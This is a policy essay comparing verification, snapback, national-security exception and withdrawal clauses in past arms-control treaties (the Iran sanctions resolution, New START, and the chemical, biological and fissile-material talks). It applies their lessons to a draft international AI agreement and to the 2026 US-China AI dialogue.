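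The Chemical Weapons Convention required 65 ratifications, from any states, to enter into force. It reached that number in October 1996, and the United States ratified in April 1997, four days before the Convention took effect. By then, the United States could not have stopped the Convention by staying out, and would have lost its say in how the new organisation worked. The drawback of such a rule is that it can bind cautious states while the most important one remains free, as Russia did until late 1997. An AI agreement would achieve little without the United States and China, so those two have a veto in practice whatever the clause requires, but there is no good reason to give forty other states one as well.

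### Sanctions that return by default

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the UN Security Council agreed to lift its sanctions. Western governments wanted a way to restore the sanctions if Iran cheated, but Russia or China could have vetoed an ordinary resolution to do so. Resolution 2231 therefore had the Council vote on whether to keep the sanctions lifted, so that a veto would bring them back.

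The United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015) gives the full procedure for restoring sanctions. Any state participating in the deal may notify the Council of what it "believes constitutes significant non-performance". The Council then has 30 days to vote on a resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted. If no member has proposed one within ten days, the Council's president must. Unless the Council adopts the resolution, six earlier resolutions apply again after the thirtieth day. A single permanent member can therefore bring the sanctions back by vetoing the new resolution, and no member can veto their return.

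The accusing state did not have to prove its accusation. It only had to believe it and send a letter, and it could call off the process within the 30 days if Iran resolved the problem. If no state had used the clause by 18 October 2025, the whole resolution would expire and the Council would end its consideration of the matter.

The United States tried to use the clause in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. In a letter circulated by the United Nations (2020), it argued that Resolution 2231 gave it a fixed right to do so, and that leaving a non-binding political arrangement could not affect that right. Most Council members rejected this, and the sanctions did not return. The drafters could have prevented the dispute by specifying whether a state that leaves the deal loses the right to restore sanctions.

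France, Germany and Britain used the clause in 2025, less than two months before it would have expired:

- **28 August.** The three governments notified the Council of significant non-performance by Iran.
- **19 September.** The Council voted on keeping the sanctions lifted, and the resolution failed.
- **26 September.** Russia and China proposed extending the arrangement until 18 April 2026 to allow more time for talks. RFE/RL (2025) reported nine votes against and two abstentions, which leaves four in favour.
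- **28 September.** The 30 days had passed without a resolution, and the three governments considered the sanctions restored.
- **18 October.** On the view of Russia, China and Iran, the sanctions had never returned, and Resolution 2231 now expired, ending them for good.

The main legal objection comes from Iran's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, which argues that the Europeans' notice had no effect because they bypassed the deal's dispute procedure and went straight to the Council. The Europeans reply that they had started that procedure in January 2020 (United Nations, 2025).

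The wording favours the Europeans. Resolution 2231 only "encourages" the participants to use the deal's dispute procedure, while its rule on restoring sanctions requires only a notification. The objection has some basis, because under the deal the accuser is expected to describe its good-faith efforts to exhaust the procedure, and the Europeans' efforts were more than five years old. But describing those efforts is a much lighter requirement than completing the procedure.

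Nobody has authoritatively settled whether the UN sanctions on Iran are in force. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) still listed two incompatible positions. On 12 March 2026 Russia and China tried to stop the Council from discussing the committee that oversees the sanctions. They lost by 11 votes to 2, according to The Express Tribune (2026), and could not use their vetoes because the question was procedural. In September the committee still had no chair and no panel of experts (The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026)). An American ambassador, quoted by VOA, accused Russia of supplying Iran with attack helicopters in January in violation of one of the restored resolutions, which Russia does not consider to be in force.

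So the clause prevented a veto from blocking the return of the sanctions, but enforcing them still required cooperation. Its drafters could have reduced this problem by keeping a committee and its experts in place while the sanctions were lifted, even with little to do. People would then have been ready to monitor compliance when the resolutions came back into force.

The clause could also restore only all of the sanctions or none of them. Resolution 2231 records Iran's warning that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop meeting its commitments. Restoring sanctions was therefore a strong threat but a poor response to a minor violation.

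An AI agreement could use the same reversal on a smaller scale. The MIRI draft sets no end date for the Technical Body's waivers of its training limits. If each waiver lapsed after a year unless the Executive Council renewed it, either the United States or China could restore the limit by vetoing the renewal. A lapsed waiver would affect one group of developers, so a veto would not bring down the whole agreement.

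### Exceptions for national security

Some states accept inspections only if they can keep certain places closed. The Additional Protocol between the United States and the IAEA, in force since 2009, doesn't apply where it would give inspectors access to activities of "direct national security significance" or to related locations and information. The United States decides for itself what qualifies. The 1998 US law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security and prohibits sending samples to foreign laboratories.

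The nuclear exception does little harm because the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows the United States to have nuclear weapons, so the IAEA isn't looking for a secret bomb programme there. The United States accepted inspections largely to show other countries that their industries would not bear the burden of inspection alone.

The chemical exception is more serious because the Convention forbids the United States to have chemical weapons. A president could refuse inspectors access to the kind of site where they would expect to find them. The Convention contains no such exemption and allows no reservations to its articles, so a refusal could be legal under US law and still violate the treaty. Other governments could pass similar laws. The gap remains theoretical because no state has requested a challenge inspection.

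National-security exceptions probably helped get the agreements approved. The US Senate attached 28 conditions to its consent to the Chemical Weapons Convention, and a version that opened every American military site to foreign inspectors might well have failed. These exceptions tend to cover the places where a violation would matter most, unlike the small quantities protocol, which exempts a state because it has little to inspect.

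Under Article VII.5 of the MIRI draft, a milder provision, the Technical Body would adapt its checks to each cluster according to how likely the chips are to run AI and how sensitive the site is. Sensitive sites might have more automated monitoring, less physical access for foreign inspectors and tighter security around their visits. No site is exempt, and the power-off rule in Article VII.3 applies to all of them. On paper, this makes verification less intrusive for the state without lowering the standard.

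In practice, the standard could drop, because the automated methods that would replace inspectors still need years of development. Until they work, the Technical Body would have to choose between weak assurance at a military data centre and an order to switch it off. The host could apparently veto that order if it sat on the Executive Council. The article also doesn't specify who decides whether a site is sensitive.

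Even a small exception could be enough for a violation. If a state had a million H100-equivalents and kept 1% of them at poorly monitored sites, those 10,000 chips could reach the draft's training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours. A cap on the number of chips at sensitive sites would not solve this. For such sites to need a year to reach the limit, the whole state could have only about 32 chips there:

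10²⁴ / (1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 × 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 32

Some other proposals set the training limit at 10²⁷ FLOP. The cap would then be about 32,000 chips, which might satisfy a defence ministry. An agreement with very low limits therefore leaves much less room for secrecy than one with high limits. Under the MIRI draft's numbers, a safer rule would let a state protect its code and data at a sensitive site only if it also accepted bandwidth limits there, which inspectors can check without seeing any code.

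### New START without inspections

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, entered into force in February 2011. Each state could deploy up to 1,550 warheads and 700 missiles and bombers, and could have up to 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not (NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms*). Either state could withdraw with three months' notice, but the treaty had no clause on suspension.

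Russia suspended New START anyway in February 2023. The *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia* (2026) gives problems with the treaty's implementation as one of the reasons. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. With the suspension, Russia also ended its regular exchange of data, and the United States responded by withholding its own. Both governments still said they would keep to the numerical limits, according to the Russian account reported by BusinessDay.

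That left the limits in place without the means to check them. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes the American compliance report for 2024, which concluded that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" during parts of that year. With inspections, the United States could have had much better evidence of this. A small excess hardly matters when each side has more than a thousand warheads, but a single training run above the limit in an AI agreement could matter a great deal. If a state suspended monitoring under such an agreement, its promise to respect the training limit would give the other parties very little assurance.

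The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed one extension of up to five years, which Russia and the United States had used in 2021. In September 2025 Russia offered to observe the main limits for another year, without verification, if the United States did the same. President Trump said it sounded like a good idea but didn't formally accept. The day before the treaty expired, Russia's foreign ministry said it assumed neither side had any remaining obligations (The Republic). The two states had not agreed on a replacement by 30 November, according to UA.News' *First conference to review nuclear weapons ban treaty opens at UN* (2026).

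With a fixed expiry date, the limits expire unless both states agree to extend them, so either state can end them by not replying to the other. The drafters could have had the limits continue until one state gave notice, which would at least have forced a government to take responsibility for ending them.

### Leaving the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft avoids the expiry problem by having unlimited duration. Under Article XV, a state may withdraw if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, a formula that the test-ban treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention also use. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice, compared with six months under the test-ban treaty and 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

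It also attaches a condition that Scher and colleagues say goes beyond the exit clauses they could find in earlier treaties. During the 12 months, the departing state has to help the others certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI. It must either transfer all its covered chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment to control approved by the Executive Council or make them permanently inoperable. After leaving, it remains subject to Protective Actions under Article XII, as are states that never joined.

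A state usually wants to leave because it wants to do what the agreement forbids. The draft requires it to destroy the equipment it would need for that, but sets no dates within the 12 months for doing so. A state with 100,000 H100-equivalents could cooperate for eleven months while keeping every chip, then refuse on the last day to destroy them. If it instead expelled the inspectors at the start, those chips could perform about 3 × 10²⁷ operations over the year, three thousand times the training limit. Drafters could improve the clause by requiring the state to switch off its large clusters on the day it gives notice and surrender a fixed share of its chips every month, so that a refusal would become obvious within days.

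The clause is even weaker against the two states that matter most. Neither Article III nor Article XV removes a departing state from the Executive Council. If the United States gave notice of withdrawal, it could presumably veto every proposal for where its chips should go until the withdrawal took effect.

Article XII allows force only as a last resort and sets conditions on its use. The acting state must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not annex territory or try to change the regime. Members also promise not to retaliate against a measured Protective Action or treat it as a provocation. This promise does not bind states that have left or never joined, so it does not apply in the cases where fighting is most likely. A treaty also can't take away a non-member's rights without its consent. The legal argument for using force against non-members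 therefore rests on self-defence, and many governments dispute that self-defence allows a strike on a threat that has not yet materialised.

The threat deters a state only if that state finds it credible. Suppose a state would gain 10 units by leaving and racing ahead unstopped, but lose 50 if it were stopped. It would stay only if it thought the chance of being stopped was above 10/60, or about 17%. A small country facing the United States and China together would probably put the chance much higher. China or the United States would have reason to put it lower, because its rival would risk nuclear war by intervening. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, citing North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons programme despite UN sanctions. An agreement of this kind does need barriers to exit, but the barrier they propose would work mostly on states that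 could be deterred without it.

They also mention stronger barriers, which the draft leaves out. Each of the two powers could install switches in the other's data centres that could shut the centres down permanently. Chips could need regular approval from several states to keep working, so a departing state's chips would stop when the other states withheld approval. States could also keep their main data centres in third countries, which could seize them.

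Of these, regular approval seems the most promising. Like the Iran clause, it needs no agreement to punish anyone, and it doesn't rely on a committee for enforcement as that clause does. However, it would apply only to new chips, and their locks would have to withstand an attack by a state that had years to prepare. Any approving state could also withhold approval during an unrelated dispute and stop another country's hospitals and banks from using AI. Approvals that last several months would reduce that risk, as would a rule that no state can withhold them alone. But that rule would not work with only two powers, because once one decided to leave, only the other would remain to withhold approval.

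The exit clause probably wouldn't deter most states from joining. A state that stays outside can't buy chips from members and faces Protective Actions anyway, so joining exposes it to no new threat of force. A state that joins does give up the secrecy of its data centres, because it has to register their locations, and it may also lose the hardware itself. At 2025 prices, 100,000 H100s cost about $3 billion.

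The comparison is different for the United States and China because, if either stays out, no effective coalition can threaten it. By joining, either country would accept that a later government could leave only by giving up its AI chips and advanced chip factories, which would be hard to get through any legislature. A clause that switched the chips off and kept them under joint seals after a state left, then returned them if it rejoined, might be easier to accept. But this clause would also shorten the breakout time if the state broke the seals.

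### Pledges that depend on rivals

Companies have also written waivers. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and, according to Semafor, would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

The waiver exists because a company that stops alone may lose customers and influence while a less careful rival builds the same model. But the waiver applies when the race is closest. If two leading companies made the same pledge and neither had a significant lead, neither would have to pause, even if both lacked adequate safeguards and would have preferred to stop together.

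A condition based on conduct would work better than one based on position. Each company could promise to pause if its rival paused, with an independent evaluator confirming that both had stopped. Both companies could keep these promises without ever pausing, so somebody still has to set a date. Russia's offer on New START was conditional in this way, and it lapsed because the United States never formally answered.

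## Arms control talks shaped by disputes over verification

Negotiators have argued about inspections for years, and some of the talks produced no treaty. Four cases are well documented: the talks on nuclear tests (1958–1963), chemical weapons (1984–1992), biological weapons (1995–2001) and material for nuclear bombs (since 1993). In each, at least one government blamed verification for the difficulties.

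That government may have been right. But a government that doesn't want an agreement can also use verification as a pretext, because objecting to weak inspections looks better than refusing to disarm. A dispute over inspections may also really be about secrets that inspectors would see, or about a military advantage that one side wants to keep.

Changes to the verification clause offer one way to tell these explanations apart. If inspections were the obstacle, settling the dispute over them should have brought agreement fairly quickly. If they were a pretext, the reluctant government should have found another objection. If secrets or advantage were at stake, governments should have changed their positions when their politics changed, even if detection of violations had not improved.

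### Three inspections a year or seven

In October 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began talks in Geneva on ending all nuclear tests. Scientists from both sides had just agreed that about 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions down to five. A small underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph, so inspectors would occasionally have to visit the site. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, note that the scientists left open who would staff the posts and how to decide on an inspection.

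The Soviet Union at first wanted a veto over each inspection. In May 1959 its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, suggested avoiding the veto by fixing the number of inspections in advance, so that nobody would have to vote on them. The two sides then had to agree on the number. American officials discussed 100 a year that June and later settled on 20. The Soviet Union offered three in August 1960, withdrew the offer in November 1961 and returned to two or three at the end of 1962.

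The United States based the number of inspections it wanted on a sampling rule of one inspection for every five tremors that instruments couldn't identify. In *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, Dean (1963) describes explaining this rule to a Soviet deputy foreign minister while serving as the chief American negotiator. Soviet scientists estimated that there were no more than 60 unidentified tremors a year, which meant 12 inspections. If the higher American estimates were right, the number could rise to 20.

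In December 1962, Khrushchev wrote to accept what he thought was Dean's offer of two to four inspections. Kennedy replied in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) that the only range Dean had mentioned was eight to ten. There is no American record of the conversation Khrushchev cited, although an American interpreter backed Dean's account. Khrushchev had thought he was closing a deal, so Kennedy's reply may well have looked to him like a retreat.

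The United States kept narrowing the gap. Time's *World Test Ban Chronology* dates an American offer of seven inspections to February 1963, and Kennedy had privately authorised his negotiator to settle at five. In March, Khrushchev told the British ambassador that he "would add not a single one". An April press report in Papers Past, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, describes a Western offer of about 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year.

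A rough calculation shows how useful the disputed inspections would have been. Suppose instruments fail to identify 60 tremors a year, and inspectors choose at random which of these to investigate and always recognise a nuclear test when they visit the site.

| Inspections a year | Chance of catching a single secret test | Chance of catching at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 17% |
| 3 | 5% | 43% |
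| 5 | 8% | 61% |
| 7 | 12% | 74% |
| 12 | 20% | 91% |

Neither three inspections nor seven would have been much use against a single test, but seven would have been considerably better than three at catching a series of ten, which is closer to what a weapons programme needs. Dean also argued that three inspections would in practice be one, because the United States would always want to keep some in reserve, and using one would start an argument about whether it could use the rest. If he was right, the chance of catching a series of ten falls from 43% with three inspections to 17% with one. But inspectors could have raised all these figures by using intelligence to pick the most suspicious tremors.

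Some of the disagreement came from a mistake by US Air Force analysts. After a series of underground tests in 1958, they concluded that the Soviet Union had many more small earthquakes than the scientists in Geneva had assumed, so many more inspections would be needed. Soviet negotiators rightly disputed this, but the analysts' work was so secret that years passed before anyone found the error.

The talks ended suddenly on 15 July 1963 when, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections. The negotiators turned to a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each country could monitor from outside, and initialled it ten days later. The ban left underground tests legal, and Burr and Montford conclude that this made them routine and contributed to the arms race.

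The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wrote in a once-secret history of its work that differences over verifying a ban on underground tests had made a complete treaty impossible. Kennedy's willingness to go down to five inspections supports this explanation, since a president using verification as a pretext would hardly have kept lowering the number he required.

Others in Washington did use verification tactically. In January 1959 President Eisenhower and his advisers agreed that if the talks broke down, they should break down over the control system. The Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted that a ban could be verified and also believed that only continued testing would keep the United States ahead, so better inspections would not have satisfied them.

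Secrecy is the most convincing explanation for Soviet resistance to inspections. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". His concern illustrates the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe between proving compliance and exposing a weakness. Soviet fears of spying also had some basis, because Eisenhower had hoped that inspections would put "qualified observers" inside the Soviet Union. Kennedy offered to accept any reasonable security rules while inspectors travelled to a site, but Khrushchev did not want them in the country at all.

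Dropping inspections made the treaty possible, but its timing depended on politics. The West had proposed versions of a limited ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, but Khrushchev rejected such a ban until late spring 1963. By then the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, Kennedy had made a conciliatory speech, and the Soviet Union was quarrelling openly with China. Averell Harriman, who negotiated the treaty for the United States, thought Khrushchev wanted to isolate China as the one country that refused to sign.

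### Chemical weapons and inspection "anywhere"

On 18 April 1984 the American vice-president, George H. W. Bush, presented a draft chemical weapons treaty in Geneva. It included an "open invitation", under which each member would admit inspectors to its military and other government facilities at 24 hours' notice, with no right to refuse. No arms control treaty had contained a comparable provision, and the superpowers had not yet carried out even routine inspections of each other's weapons under a treaty.

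The Soviet Union rejected the proposal, and some American allies also thought it too intrusive. A Soviet text reproduced by the Marxists Internet Archive calls it a ploy "to rule out any possibility of further progress". The state owned nearly all Soviet industry, so Soviet negotiators also objected that the open invitation would have covered their chemical plants but not privately owned American ones. The United States later changed the draft to address this.

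The accusation of a pretext was plausible, because the Reagan administration was asking Congress for money to make new nerve gas weapons and had good reason to expect a Soviet refusal. But evidence that it expected a refusal would not show that it wanted the talks to fail. It might have thought that only very intrusive inspections could detect cheating by a closed society.

In August 1987 the Soviet Union accepted mandatory challenge inspections with no right of refusal. Two months later it invited foreign diplomats to its chemical weapons site at Shikhany. Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in the Soviet Union since 1984. He wanted to cut military spending and was more willing than his predecessors to allow foreign inspections. The technology for finding hidden chemical weapons had not changed in any important way over the same period.

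The same reversal was happening in the talks on the INF Treaty, which eliminated the two countries' medium-range missiles. American negotiators had asked for the right to inspect suspected sites that neither side had declared. When it seemed the Soviet Union might agree, American officials had to consider that Soviet inspectors could arrive at short notice at American weapons factories and intelligence sites. In late summer 1987, the United States proposed a narrower system.

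The Reagan administration argued publicly that a total ban on the missiles would be easier to verify than the partial limits discussed earlier. This was a fair point, since a single missile seen in the open would now prove a violation. But it applied less well to missiles hidden in undeclared buildings, which the broader inspection right was meant to find. The INF Treaty, signed in December 1987, confined inspectors to declared sites and factory gates, so each side learned a good deal about the places the other had chosen to list and very little about anywhere else.

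The chemical talks took five more years. Western governments ran trial inspections at their own military bases and chemical plants, and found that inspectors could learn a lot that had nothing to do with chemical weapons. Britain in particular developed managed access in response. In 1991 the United States, Britain, Australia and Japan proposed a weaker form of challenge inspection that gave the host more time before entry and more room to negotiate what inspectors could see.

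This retreat helped negotiators finish the treaty. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* argues that the United States sped up the talks with two concessions. It dropped its demand for inspections "any time, anywhere", and it promised to destroy its whole stockpile and never to use chemical weapons, even in retaliation. The foundation opposed the treaty and meant this as criticism, but its account of the sequence is plausible. Negotiators completed the text in September 1992. By then, the 24 hours allowed in the American draft had grown to as many as 108, although a request was still enough to start an inspection.

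If the 1984 US proposal was a pretext, it was a risky one, because the Soviet Union accepted it three years later. The United States then had to work out which parts of its own demand it could accept. The desire to protect secrets explains both sides' later bargaining better than either sincere technical disagreement or pretext does. Iraq's use of poison gas in the 1980s and the end of the Cold War also gave governments strong reasons to finish the Chemical Weapons Convention.

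### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme, which Russia acknowledged in 1992. In 1991, members of the convention had asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to find out whether there was any scientific way to verify compliance.

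VEREX met four times in 1992 and 1993 and examined 21 possible measures, including satellite observation, declarations, interviews, sampling and permanent monitoring. The experts concluded that no single measure could show whether a state was complying, but that some combinations would be useful. This was a more encouraging result for governments that wanted better information than for those that wanted proof.

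A ban on germ weapons is harder to verify than a ban on chemical shells because a state doesn't need to store many germs. A laboratory can keep a few vials and grow a large quantity within days or weeks, using the same kind of tanks that make vaccines. Suppose inspections produce ambiguous findings at 60% of weapons plants and 50% of innocent ones. If a plant had a 1% chance of being a weapons plant before the inspection, an ambiguous finding raises that chance to only 1.2%.

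In 1994 the members created the Ad Hoc Group to draft a legally binding protocol, and it began work in 1995. By 2001 governments still disagreed on hundreds of points. That March the group's chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, proposed a compromise known as the composite text.

Under the composite text, states would have declared their biological defence programmes, their highest-security laboratories and certain other plants, such as vaccine factories. A new organisation would have chosen some of these sites at random for short visits, with two weeks' notice, to check that the declarations were accurate. The host would have decided how much the visitors could see.

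States could also have requested an investigation, for which the composite text combined the voting defaults of the chemical and test-ban treaties. An investigation of a suspicious outbreak or attack would normally have gone ahead unless the Executive Council voted to stop it. Because laboratories were more sensitive for their owners, investigating a suspect one would have required approval from a majority of the council members present and voting.

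The United States rejected the text of the biological weapons protocol on 25 July 2001, and the talks collapsed that summer. The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, said the protocol would "not improve our ability to verify compliance" and would put national security and business secrets at risk, according to the US State Department's *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would Not Achieve its Objectives* (2001). The United States also feared that other states would use the protocol to attack export controls on biological equipment. The Acronym Institute reported from Geneva that the United States rejected the whole idea of a legally binding protocol rather than asking for amendments.

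Three British academics, Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, called the US decision "a huge mistake based on illogical assessments". A protocol that detected few violations could still have been better than a convention with no visits at all. But weak visits might have done harm if a cheating government could cite a visit that found no violations as proof of its innocence. The answer depends largely on whether other governments would have accepted such a visit as proof, which was never tested because the protocol was rejected.

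Mahley's two main objections were hard to resolve together, because each concession on secrecy made it easier to argue that the protocol couldn't verify compliance. Letting the host decide what visitors saw protected company secrets but made the visits less likely to find anything, while a right to open every door would have made visits more useful but riskier for honest firms. Negotiators reached a tolerable compromise on chemical weapons because an inspector can test for a listed nerve agent without learning a company's whole process. That is harder in a biological laboratory, where the information that shows what the work is for is often the secret itself.

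Good evidence supports the secrets explanation. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that the United States had been running secret biological defence projects. In one, the CIA copied a Soviet germ bomb. In another, a Pentagon team built a small germ production plant from commercially bought parts. The government maintained that the projects were defensive and legal, but it had not reported them in the convention's voluntary exchanges of information. The plant gave Washington something to hide from visitors and also supported its technical objection, because it showed how easily a state could set up production unnoticed.

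Some of the evidence suggests that the American objections were a pretext. The Bush administration disliked binding multilateral agreements in general, and it offered no changes that would have made the protocol acceptable. But American officials had also argued for weaker visits under President Clinton, so the doubts predated the Bush administration.

The protocol might have failed even without the American rejection. According to the Acronym Institute, some diplomats suspected that other delegations had praised the text only to "score cheap points", expecting the United States to reject it. Several governments still wanted the protocol to loosen export controls, which Western countries would have resisted. *Deep Disappointment But Restrained Reactions to US Decision* (Rissanen 2001) reports that the harshest criticism came from Cuba and Iran, while China and India had made no individual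 public comment by early August. Their silence is weak evidence that the protocol had less support than it appeared to.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention returned to verification in 2022, when they set up a working group on seven topics, including compliance and verification. The group's ninth session, in August 2026, ended with a brief procedural report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). By the end of that month, the group's draft report was in its seventh revision, with one session left before a December deadline. In late November, Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, was still urging members to make sure that any new measures cover threats to agriculture and equipment, and risks that AI makes worse. Governments still had no agreed way to verify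 the convention, 54 years after they agreed on it.

### A treaty on bomb material that never reached negotiation

A fissile material treaty would ban the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for nuclear weapons. In December 1993 the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote a resolution calling for one. In March 1995 the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva adopted a mandate, written by the Canadian ambassador Gerald Shannon, to negotiate a treaty that was "internationally and effectively verifiable".

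The Shannon mandate didn't define "effectively". American officials had usually taken it to mean detecting a militarily significant violation early enough to respond. On that definition, the same inspections can be effective against one state and not another. A large plant may separate about eight tonnes of plutonium from spent reactor fuel each year. If inspectors can measure it to within 1%, as much as 80 kilograms could go missing within the margin of error, which is enough for ten bombs at the IAEA's figure of eight kilograms each. Ten more warheads would make almost no difference to a state with 4,000, but would enlarge an arsenal of 50 by a fifth.

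In 2004 the United States announced that it no longer believed the treaty could be effectively verified. It objected that inspections extensive enough to work could compromise "core national security interests" and would be "so costly that many countries will be hesitant to accept" them, as quoted by the Acronym Institute. American experts went to Geneva that September to explain this position. The Arms Control Association reported that foreign diplomats were mostly unpersuaded and that the Americans avoided saying whether they still accepted the 1995 mandate. In 2006 the United States proposed a treaty text without international verification.

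The objection had some substance. The United States and several other countries use highly enriched uranium in naval reactors and keep the design of the fuel secret. Inspectors would have had to either trust that uranium set aside for submarines was not going into bombs or learn how the fuel was made. But a state could raise the same objection to many verification systems, and the American government did not publish enough of its analysis for others to check its conclusion.

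President Obama reversed the policy. On 29 May 2009 the Conference on Disarmament agreed to begin negotiations, again on the basis of effective verification. Ford (2009), in *FMCT Verification*, complained that the new administration had accepted the mandate without explaining why its predecessor's conclusions were wrong. Ford had served in the Bush administration and was defending its work, but his complaint was reasonable. If successive administrations announce opposite conclusions about the same technology within five years and explain neither in full, other states will suspect that the conclusions follow from policy rather than from the technology.

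The change made little difference, because Pakistan then stopped the Conference from starting the talks. A single member can do this because the Conference decides by consensus. Pakistan's main objection was that a ban on future production would leave India with a larger existing stock of material. After both countries tested nuclear weapons in 1998, Munir Akram, then Pakistan's ambassador to the Conference, had warned that this disparity could "erode the stability of nuclear deterrence". Mian and Nayyar report that Pakistan agreed to negotiate that year under American pressure, but said it would raise the problem of unequal stockpiles.

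A state with a smaller stockpile has a reason to delay a ban on producing weapons material. Suppose one country has 600 kilograms and its rival has 300, and each can make another 50 a year. A ban now would fix the ratio at two to one. After ten more years of production, the totals would be 1,100 and 800, or about 1.4 to one. Better inspections would not change Pakistan's reasons for waiting, because even perfectly verified compliance would leave it with the smaller stockpile.

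Before 2009, several disputes held up talks on a fissile material cutoff treaty. The United States withdrew its support for the agreed mandate for part of that time, and governments also refused to start one negotiation unless they got another, for example on weapons in space. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fissile Material Cutoff Treaty FMCT Fact Sheet* (2023) therefore oversimplifies this period when it blames Pakistan, with backing from China, for blocking discussion every year since 2000. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *FMCT Perspectives* found that both nuclear-armed states and others had concerns that negotiators would have to address. Some of the support for the treaty may also have involved little commitment, since a government could endorse it every year without expecting talks to begin.

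Verification was a real dispute from 2004 to 2009, though perhaps partly a pretext on the American side. But the talks still didn't start when the United States gave way on the verification clause, because the more basic dispute was about which countries would gain an advantage. Negotiators could help by deciding whether the treaty covers existing stocks before they argue about how to inspect them, although Pakistan and India might find that question harder than verification.

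### How far the lesson goes

The test-ban and chemical weapons talks are the best evidence that negotiators can sometimes settle a dispute over inspections by changing what inspectors need to see. In 1963 they excluded underground tests, which would have required visits to verify, and underground testing continued for decades. In 1992 they let host countries cover up what was irrelevant, but challenge inspections became slower and less thorough than the United States had originally proposed.

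The limited test ban had been available for years before Khrushchev wanted it, and the Soviet Union accepted chemical inspections only after its leadership changed, so neither case shows that better drafting is enough. The biological talks support a narrower point, that protecting secrets can remove most of a verification system's value when the evidence of compliance is itself secret. The fissile material talks don't support the lesson at all, because better verification won't persuade a government that objects to an agreement's result.

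Four famous cases also can't show how often disputes over verification prevent agreement. People remember these talks because the arguments were long and public. At other times governments have accepted weak verification with little argument, as they did for biological weapons in 1972.

A negotiator who suspects that a demand for inspections is a pretext can test this by offering to accept them. In 1987 the Soviet Union did roughly this, and the United States responded by asking for less. The response showed that both governments had secrets to protect, which the final treaty accommodated, but it didn't prove that the earlier American demand was insincere.

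## Verification in government talks on AI

The United States and China began a formal dialogue on AI in 2026, but it had not progressed far enough for them to argue about inspections. By the end of November they had agreed to keep talking and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, and their presidents had reached a spoken understanding on military AI. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that a dispute over verification slowed the talks. President Trump said he was cautious because new rules might cause the United States to lose its lead.

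### A dialogue and an incident channel

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May but signed nothing, according to Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in New York. The system would cover AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026).

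Xi then paid a state visit to Washington, and both governments announced the outcome when it ended. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, a further exchange by November, and a communication channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese version in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) is almost the same but refers to AI throughout.

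The White House also announced that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry would say only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The difference does little harm while American officials use the term for AI in general. But a binding text in two languages would need a single definition, because under the MIRI draft's much narrower definition of superintelligence, there might be nothing to report through a channel for "SI incidents".

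A first session of the dialogue has probably taken place. According to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, China's commerce ministry said that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng had held one during their trade talks of 20 to 23 September and would hold the next before the end of November. It is unclear whether they held that next session, or whether both governments counted the presidents' November meeting in Shenzhen instead. The announcements gave no consequence for missing the deadline.

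The channel also seems to have been unfinished after the summit. On 3 October, a week after both governments announced it, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) still described the notification system as something the United States would propose.

### What Bessent promised in November

Bessent gave the most detailed official description of the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. In the prepared text, quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he expected the two sides "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". They would also discuss how to keep humans in command of the technology. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) reports that the channel would let either country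 promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models.

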